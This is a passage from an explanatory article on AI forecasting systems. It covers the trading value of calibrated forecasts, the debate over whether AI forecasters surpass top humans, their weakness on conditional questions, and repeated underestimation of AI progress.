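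For a trader, even 54% would be a large advantage. Consider an AI that looks at contracts priced at 50 cents, says 64% for half of them and 36% for the other half, and is right about those odds. For the events that happen, its average forecast is

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

This is Alexander's lowest estimate. A trader who followed the AI would win 64% of the bets and earn 28% on the money staked, before costs. The veterans in the Crystal Ball game, who had seen the next day's newspaper, were right 63% of the time. So by Alexander's measure, a forecaster could be close to the limit of what is predictable and still leave a lot of money for a better one to make.

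The trend so far slightly favours Alexander, but the results don't settle the dispute. The bots' rapid progress from early 2025 to spring 2026 supports his view, while Kapoor and Narayanan predicted a ceiling at the human level, and the bots have so far matched the professionals without clearly beating them. The small improvement between spring and summer could be the start of a plateau or just noise. On 20 August, according to de Neufville, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions.

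He is less confident about conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at these, and experts he consulted think they are still behind the best humans. Share traders constantly need conditional forecasts, such as how oil prices will move if a war starts.

AI progress may be the clearest case where forecasters could improve. Alexander writes that the best humans and AI systems have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. Some experts doubt that these misses form a pattern. If they do, a better forecaster could correct at least part of the error, because irreducible error should produce surprises in both directions. A trader could profit from that correction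 while prices still reflected the mistake.
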